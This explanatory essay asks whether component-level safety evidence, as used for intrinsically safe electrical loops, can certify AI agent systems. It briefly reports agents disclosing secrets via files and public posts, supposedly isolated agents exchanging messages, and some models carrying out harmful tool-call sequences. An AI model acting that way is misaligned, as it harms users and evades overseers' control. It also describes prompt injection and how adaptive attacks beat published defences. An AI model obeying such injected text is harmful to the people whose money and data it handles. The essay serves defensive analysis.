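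|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes every change that could occur while the tool runs | A booking adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its rules, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there | The Airlock waits too long before a deadline |
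| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified | Somebody changes a request after the proof has passed |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records describe the real world correctly | A payment goes out without an entry in the register |
| Adequacy | Keeping to the written rules gives the protection that the parties specified | The spending limit leaves out a type of charge |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password for the mailbox |

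Ciliberto and colleagues have proved that the guarantees follow from these conditions, and they provide a version of the proofs that the Lean proof assistant can check. The proofs don't show that the conditions hold in a real deployment. For example, a programmer can prove that a payment routine records each instruction before sending it, but this doesn't ensure that the payment company will respect the stated limit. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest labelling each condition according to whether the parties have proved it, made somebody responsible for it, reduced the risk of failure or accepted that risk.

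Even if all seven conditions hold, the written protection may not be what the parties wanted. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. A hotel could also word its description to get a high rating from the AI model, and the proof would then show only that the rating is at least 7.

### Combining separately proved tools

Ciliberto and colleagues also let developers package tools as modules, each with its own proofs of coverage and fidelity. Developers can then combine a payment module with a booking module in one contract and reuse both sets of proofs.

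The combination is valid only if running one module changes the other only in ways the idle module's developer allowed for. Suppose a hotel charges an earlier payment while the agent is making a new booking. This is acceptable if the payment module's developer allowed for late charges. If not, the proofs don't apply to the pair, even though each is correct for its own module.

Some of the remaining work is as simple as the loop check. If two payment services share a budget of 2,000 euros, and one is limited to 1,200 and the other to 800, their total spending cannot exceed the budget. The integrator adds these limits just as they add the capacitances of a transmitter and its cable. But compatibility depends on everything the tools might do while running, and no standard list of numbers describes that.

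So far, the method covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues propose measuring whether agents can find proofs in time and the total resources they use to complete useful work, but they leave that evaluation for later. The theorems are therefore good evidence that the design is logically sound, but not that it is practical.

### Why component evidence does not yet support system claims

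*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda for vehicles, drones and other machines that use large general-purpose models. It draws on discussions at a specialist seminar and lists four challenges, the third of which is using evidence about components to support claims about the complete system.

The evidence comes in forms that are hard to combine. One team may prove a property of a small neural network for a specified set of inputs, another may measure a failure rate in simulated traffic, and a third may record how often a monitor intervenes on the road. Each result is useful, but none implies that the vehicle is safe. Zheng and colleagues argue against merging such results into a single confidence score, because the results differ in strength and depend on different assumptions.

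Information can also lose its meaning as it passes between components. If a camera model misses a pedestrian, the vehicle could hit the pedestrian even if the planning software correctly proves that its route avoids everything on its map. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the camera model to supply, along with the label "pedestrian", the supporting evidence, the time and place to which the label applies, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions in which the result is reliable. A barrier's certificate needs no such explanation because 28 V means the same thing to the makers of the barrier and the transmitter.

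The agenda calls for better theory on how uncertainty passes from one component to the next, and on how much evidence remains valid after a developer updates a model. In principle, an integrator could keep the rest of the evidence if the new model satisfies the same contract. Zheng and colleagues caution, however, that a written contract for a learned component documents the properties people expect of it but does not guarantee them.

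In the meantime, Zheng and colleagues recommend limiting what the model can do. A monitor watches the machine, and a simpler controller, whose safety engineers have verified, takes over if the main controller approaches a limit. They say tests can help set the threshold for this switch, but stress that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee. Like Ciliberto and colleagues, they rely on a small part that engineers can check instead of trying to certify the whole model.

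### What AI integrators receive

Companies that build AI systems usually buy access to a model and receive documents about it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build on them, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents. Some open-source models are exempt. Many developers also publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran before releasing a model.

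The Act does not present this documentation as a set of limits, so treating it as the equivalent of a barrier's certificate is an interpretation. It is still a useful way to see which entries an integrator could compare with a requirement:

| Entry | Usual source | Can the integrator compare it with a requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | EU documentation | Yes, with the longest text that the system will handle |
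| Types and formats of inputs and outputs | EU documentation | Yes, by matching them |
| Software and tools needed for integration | EU documentation | Yes, by matching them |
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | EU documentation | Partly, by judging whether the planned use fits |
| Architecture and number of parameters | EU documentation | No, because neither sets a limit on behaviour |
| Source and type of training data | EU documentation | No, for the same reason |
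| Success rate of attacks hidden in web pages or emails | System card | Only if the tests resemble the planned system and its attackers |
| Rate of refusing harmful requests | System card | Only for requests similar to those in the test |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | System card | Partly, when deciding which safeguards the system needs |

The entries that an integrator can compare directly mostly show whether the system will work, whereas the loop check shows only whether the loop is safe.

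The Act also requires providers to document their evaluation results for regulators, who can request them. Annex XII does not list those results in the minimum documentation that providers must give integrators, so a company building on a model may have to rely on whatever the developer decides to publish.

A test result in a system card also differs from a limit such as Uo, which covers the worst case for every unit of a barrier. A reported success rate of 1% for hidden attacks is an average for the attacks the developer tried, and a different attack might succeed much more often. Even if none of 1,000 independent attempts had succeeded, the true rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

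Integrators can find firmer limits in the tools around the model. Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to spend no more than 2,000 euros a week. The model's documentation contains no comparable figure, but the company's bank may enforce a daily limit on the account. A limit of 250 euros a day would meet the requirement, since it allows at most 1,750 a week, but a limit of 500 would allow 3,500. This works only if the assistant has no other way to spend money, so the integrator also has to check the permissions of every other tool.

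## Whether the premises hold for AI systems

Suppose a small company wants an assistant that reads messages from its suppliers, answers them and pays their invoices. An integrator builds it from four parts. A different organisation has assessed each part alone and found it acceptable:

| Part | What it does | Result of the separate assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads text and decides what to do next | Refuses nearly all the harmful requests in its developer's tests |
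| Email tool | Reads the company's inbox and sends messages | Connects only to the company's own mailbox |
| Payment tool | Pays from the company's account and lists past payments | Cannot exceed the limit that the bank enforces |
| Content filter | Blocks text that it classifies as harmful | Catches 99% of the harmful text in a test set |

Comparing limits was enough to verify the hydrogen loop because five premises held for it. These premises mostly hold for the money the assistant spends, but most of them fail for the text it reads and writes.

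### Measuring the harm

Ignition depends on a few quantities that a laboratory can measure. The assistant's nearest equivalent is money, because the bank can calculate the exact maximum the company can lose through the payment tool. If the company can bear a loss of 250 euros a day, it doesn't need to know why the model made a bad payment, just as a certifier doesn't need to know what broke the wire. The integrator can also count the messages the assistant sends, the people who receive them and the records it opens.

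Counting doesn't measure the harm that a message's contents could do. One email to a supplier could confirm a delivery date, and another of the same length to the same supplier could disclose everyone's salary. Hydrogen ignites at the same energy in every plant, but the harm an email does depends on its meaning, its reader and what the company has promised to keep private.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out that people disagree about what is dangerous. A program that damages Bob but spares Alice may be safe by Alice's standard. Franco and Gershenson therefore leave danger undefined and ask whether anyone could predict that an agent will run a program already known to be dangerous.

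There is a proof that no method can predict, for every agent, whether it will do harm. An agent that can run any program on a general-purpose computer could run a harmless program first, and a dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. To predict whether this agent does harm, we would have to predict whether the harmless program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, prediction becomes possible in principle, but the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient general method.

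The theorem matters less for this assistant than its title suggests, because the assistant can only call an email tool and a payment tool and cannot run arbitrary programs. The theorem also allows a method as cautious as the loop comparison, which would approve some safe agents and reject any it could not decide about. The lack of an agreed measure of the harm in a message is a more serious obstacle.

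### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A spending cap at the bank, like the barrier's 28 V limit, holds whatever the other parts do. Even if the model misreads an invoice or follows a criminal's instructions, the bank refuses any payment that would exceed the cap.

A permission scope similarly limits actions by listing what a tool's credential, such as a password or digital key, allows the tool to do. If the email credential allows reading and sending but not deleting, nothing in the model's input can make the tool delete a message. Scopes have to be specific to be useful. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized". For example, a credential for the company's bank account might let the assistant add new payees when the company only meant it to pay existing ones.

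The integrator also has to choose the right kind of cap. A limit of 100 euros per payment doesn't limit the total, because 50 payments could still total 5,000 euros. A cap on the total has to count fees and pending payments. If it left out pending payments, two payments requested at the same moment could both be approved against the same remaining budget.

The model and the content filter have no comparable limits, because their performance depends on what they receive. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent will read. *New prompt injection papers*, by the software developer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025), describes a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks and against attempts to get models to break their rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks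 succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12.

Those tests date from October 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current defences. They still show that a result on a fixed test set, such as the filter's 99%, is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

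### Paths that the assessments leave out

An integrator has to know every path by which one part can affect another. This is easier in software than in wiring, where a crushed cable can create a new path. A programmer can send every tool call through one gateway, which refuses any call not on a list and records the rest.

However, harmful text can travel along the permitted paths. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents that dealt with strangers as well as their owners, states that a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data because it processes both in the same form. A stranger's email could therefore influence the payment tool through the model, although a diagram of the assistant would show no connection between the stranger and the bank. On a barrier, Um limits what can arrive from the ordinary side. Limiting the length of emails would not give the same protection,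 because a harmful instruction can be one short sentence.

The same study found that sensitive information can also leave by unexpected routes. Agents sometimes disclosed it in files they wrote, in summaries of tool output, or in posts to a public channel, even when users could not see the model's intermediate reasoning.

A tool may depend on parts that the integrator has never seen. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a server that passes requests on to a second server. If the assistant's email tool worked this way, text inserted at the second server would reach the model as though it came from the first, and the company could not check the chain. The findings on such combinations are preliminary. The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated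 from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The assistant could get around even the spending cap by emailing a supplier and promising to buy 10,000 euros of goods. The payment tool would have worked perfectly, but the company might have to honour the promise or argue about it in court.

### Adding the values of the parts

The capacitances in a loop add, and less capacitance is always safer. Spending caps and a technical quantity called privacy loss behave the same way.

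Suppose the company also has the assistant email three statistical summaries of its customers' purchases. Differential privacy protects the customers by adding random noise to each summary, so that the result hardly depends on any one person's records. A method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

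Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means the results reveal less about whether a given person's records are in the database. Under basic composition, the losses of separate releases add. If the three summaries have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^0.5 × e^0.5 × e^1 = e^2, or about 7.4, so the total loss is at most 2. If the company allows a total of 2, it has to refuse a fourth summary with a loss of 0.25, just as the integrator had to refuse the 400 m cable.

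The sum is valid under these conditions:

- all the releases use the same definition of one person's records;
- each release uses fresh noise, independent of the noise in the others;
- the total includes every release about those people, including any from other systems; and
- nobody can see the original records by another route.

A later summary may depend on the results of earlier ones, as long as it stays within its own ε whatever those results were. The model can also rewrite a finished summary or send it to anyone without adding to the loss. Because the limit holds whatever is done with the summary afterwards, ε is unusually similar to an entity parameter.

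Differential privacy covers only a small part of the assistant's work. A supplier who asks whether the company has paid an invoice wants an answer that depends on one record, and differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any single record. Somebody at the company also has to decide how much total privacy loss its customers should accept, whereas experiments with hydrogen determined the barrier's limit of 83 nanofarads.

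Other properties do not simply add. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each be unable to do something forbidden and still be able to do it together. For example, if one agent can read bank details but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read bank details, together they could leak the details. Spera acknowledges that the result is mathematically simple and that security researchers have known about similar effects for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Such dependencies are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they cause harm. Spera has a provisional patent on methods described in the paper, and so has an interest in the problem being important.

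The proof alone does not rule out an entity method for AI. A certified barrier, a certified transmitter and 400 m of undamaged cable are also unacceptable together, and comparing their limits reveals the problem. An entity method for AI would likewise need the information published about the parts to reveal unsafe combinations. In Spera's framework such information can do this, because a fast algorithm can work out everything a set of abilities makes possible, but only after someone has listed every rule by which the abilities combine.

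### Experiments on parts that passed alone

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested how often parts that are acceptable alone fail together. They studied the harness, which is the software around a model, including its memory, instructions and tools. Some agents update these parts themselves as they gain experience. The researchers took pairs of updates to different parts, none designed to cause harm, and ran each task in four ways: with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and neither update made the agent less useful.

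| Set of test tasks | Pairs that were safe alone | Pairs that failed together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

Checking every pair would also have missed some failures. Among groups of three updates that were safe individually and in pairs, 15 of 138 failed on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 failed on Agent Security Bench. The number of combinations grows quickly, too. With ten versions each of the memory, the instructions and the tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 groups of three, and one more version of any part adds 120 combinations.

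These results are strong evidence against relying on separate approvals, because the experiment ruled out the obvious alternative explanation that one of the updates was already unsafe. The rates are less informative because they vary tenfold with the choice of tasks, 11 pairs are too few for a reliable percentage, and all the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B.

In an example from the same work, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to those the group can reach. Each is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. This suggests that the missing information was the users and accounts involved. Listing them would reveal the problem, whereas labelling each update "safe" would not.

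*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried a check based on lists of this kind. Skills are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent new abilities. The researchers collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and used a scanner to look for eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. The scanner found no forbidden combination in 651 of the skills when it checked each one alone. Those 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and the scanner found a forbidden combination in 47,075 of them, or 22%.

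Most of these were false alarms. Based on a person's review of 200 sampled hits, with two AI models giving a first opinion, an estimated 18% of all hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). An integrator who rejected every flagged combination would get four or five false alarms for each real risk. When a loop fails the check, an engineer can usually fix it by changing the cable, but a user who needs both skills in a flagged combination may have no substitute for either.

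The experiment also suggests that an assistant with fewer parts isn't always safer. In one test the researchers kept a harmful request the same and changed only the installed skills. The models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Removing a capability can only reduce what the assistant can do, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more careful. Removing a safeguard, such as the content filter, increases the risk.

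### Keeping the assistant as assessed

The installed loop has to match the documented one. This should be easier to ensure with software. A file's digital fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character, so a company can check in seconds that it has received the exact version a laboratory assessed. A buyer of barriers has to rely on factory audits for this. Ciliberto and colleagues use a related technique, remote attestation, which lets both parties to a contract verify the software that enforces it before they sign.

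This works only for software that the company can inspect. Many companies use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so they cannot calculate the fingerprint themselves. They depend on the developer to keep the model unchanged, or at least to announce changes and leave the old version available long enough for them to test the new one.

An integrator can approve a replacement transmitter by comparing its limits with the old one's, but models have no published limits that allow this comparison. When Wang and colleagues gave the same skills and the same harmful request to several Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence of tool calls in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the first stage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The study compared models and did not test an update in a working system, but it shows that changing only the model can change the result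 completely. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component's contract have its own version history and be updated when the model, its training data or its conditions of use change.

The assistant's behavior can also change without an update. A transmitter has the same capacitance whatever pressure it measured last week, but a model's next action depends on the conversation so far and anything it retrieves from memory. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, treats memory as a security boundary for this reason. If the assistant saves a stranger's message in January, that message could affect a payment in March, and tests before installation could not have included it.

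Zhang and colleagues address this problem by monitoring the agent during use. Their monitor keeps a map of which updates might interact, and checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. It had to check between 20% and 34% of proposed actions, and reduced the rate of joint failures to at most 1.27% on each set of tasks. This is much lower than 14%, but it is a measured rate rather than a guaranteed limit. The method also requires checking throughout use, whereas an intrinsically safe loop is verified by one calculation before installation.

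### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) comes closer to an entity comparison, because it lets an integrator check a combination by listing a few properties of each part. It says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data; and
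- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. A session ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context.

Meta's reason is that nobody has solved prompt injection. The most damaging attacks need hostile text to enter the system, reach something valuable and then cause an action. Removing any one property blocks these attacks, even if the model treats everything it reads as trustworthy. Meta adapted the idea from two earlier ones. Under a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser project, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), programmers may use at most two of the following together: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content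 and external communication.

The company's email tool has all three properties by itself, since it reads strangers' messages, holds private ones and can send replies. Suppose the integrator removes its ability to send, and the payment tool displays no text written by outsiders:

| Tools in the assistant | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive access | Can act or communicate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
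| Read-only email tool | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Payment tool | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Both tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |

Each tool passes the rule alone but the pair fails it, so the integrator can spot the dangerous combination without testing the tools together. The integrator could then let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or have a person approve every payment. Meta also suggests that toolmakers declare which properties their tools have. These declarations would work much like entity parameters, except that they would give only a yes or no where a barrier's certificate gives a number.

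Willison praised the rule for covering harmful actions, which his own version had left out, as well as stolen data. He then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe, although that pair can do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's email could cause an assistant with no access to secrets to send abuse to every supplier. Meta has since revised the diagram.

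Another weakness is that the rule covers only one session. The assistant could save a stranger's message while reading email on Monday and retrieve it while making payments on Tuesday. Both sessions might appear to pass unless the integrator counted the memory as an untrustworthy input. The rule also ignores amounts, so a payment tool capped at 1 euro counts the same as one capped at 1 million euros.

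Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it. Passing the rule therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is safe, although failing it is a good reason to add supervision. Passing the electrical comparison does show that a loop is safe to the required standard.

### Narrowing the interfaces until the premises hold

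An integrator could accept all these objections and restrict the assistant until they no longer apply. Suppose the assistant may pay only 12 approved suppliers, only for invoices that match an order, and never more than 250 euros a day. It may reply only with one of 16 standard messages. The company erases the assistant's memory every night and runs a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. The company then knows the most it can lose in payments, and the assistant can't promise to buy anything unless one of the standard messages contains such a promise.

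If an assistant can only choose among 16 fixed messages, the information it can leak is measurable. Choosing one conveys at most 4 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so a manipulated assistant would need at least 14 messages to disclose one to a supplier who knew the code. With free text, it could do so in a single email. The choice of recipient and the time of sending could carry a little more information than the fixed messages alone. An integrator could add up these amounts and set a limit, much as for capacitance in an intrinsically safe loop.

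The drawback is that the assistant can no longer do much of what the company wanted, such as negotiating a delivery date, explaining a disputed invoice or paying a new supplier in an emergency. An ordinary program without a language model could do most of what remains. FISCO involves a similar trade-off because it fixes the limits for a whole network in advance, but a FISCO transmitter still measures pressure as well as any other.

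*AgentKernel* shows how quickly strict rules become impractical. Its example session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret), and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). If the whole session takes the worst label of each kind, it becomes untrusted and secret, and most of the memory is unusable. The same rule applies to loops, where one ib part makes the whole loop ib. Plants can usually avoid the problem by buying ia equipment, but almost any useful session with an assistant will include something secret and something from an outside source.

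Human approval keeps more of the model's usefulness but takes someone's time. Meta concedes that it works poorly for some tasks, such as a process that runs in the background. For payments, refunds and bookings, where the possible loss is easy to count, narrow limits may reduce usefulness only a little and are worth having. They reduce it most where the company wanted the model for its ability to handle unexpected text.

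| Premise | Electrical loop | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A few measurable quantities determine the harm | True for ignition, which depends on voltage, current, power and stored energy | True for money and some privacy losses; no agreed measure for the content of messages |
| Each part keeps to its limits whatever is connected | True for a certified source and any load that supplies no energy | True for caps and permissions enforced outside the model; false for the model and the filter |
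| The documents cover every path between the parts | Largely true, because of rules on insulation, earthing and cables | Possible for tool calls through one gateway; false for instructions hidden in ordinary text |
| The parts' values combine simply, and less is safer | True for most loops with one linear source | True for spending and privacy loss under stated conditions; separate safety approvals do not combine |
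| The system in service is the one assessed | True if the plant controls replacements, cables and earthing | Possible for a fixed copy of the software; difficult with hosted models, updates and memory |
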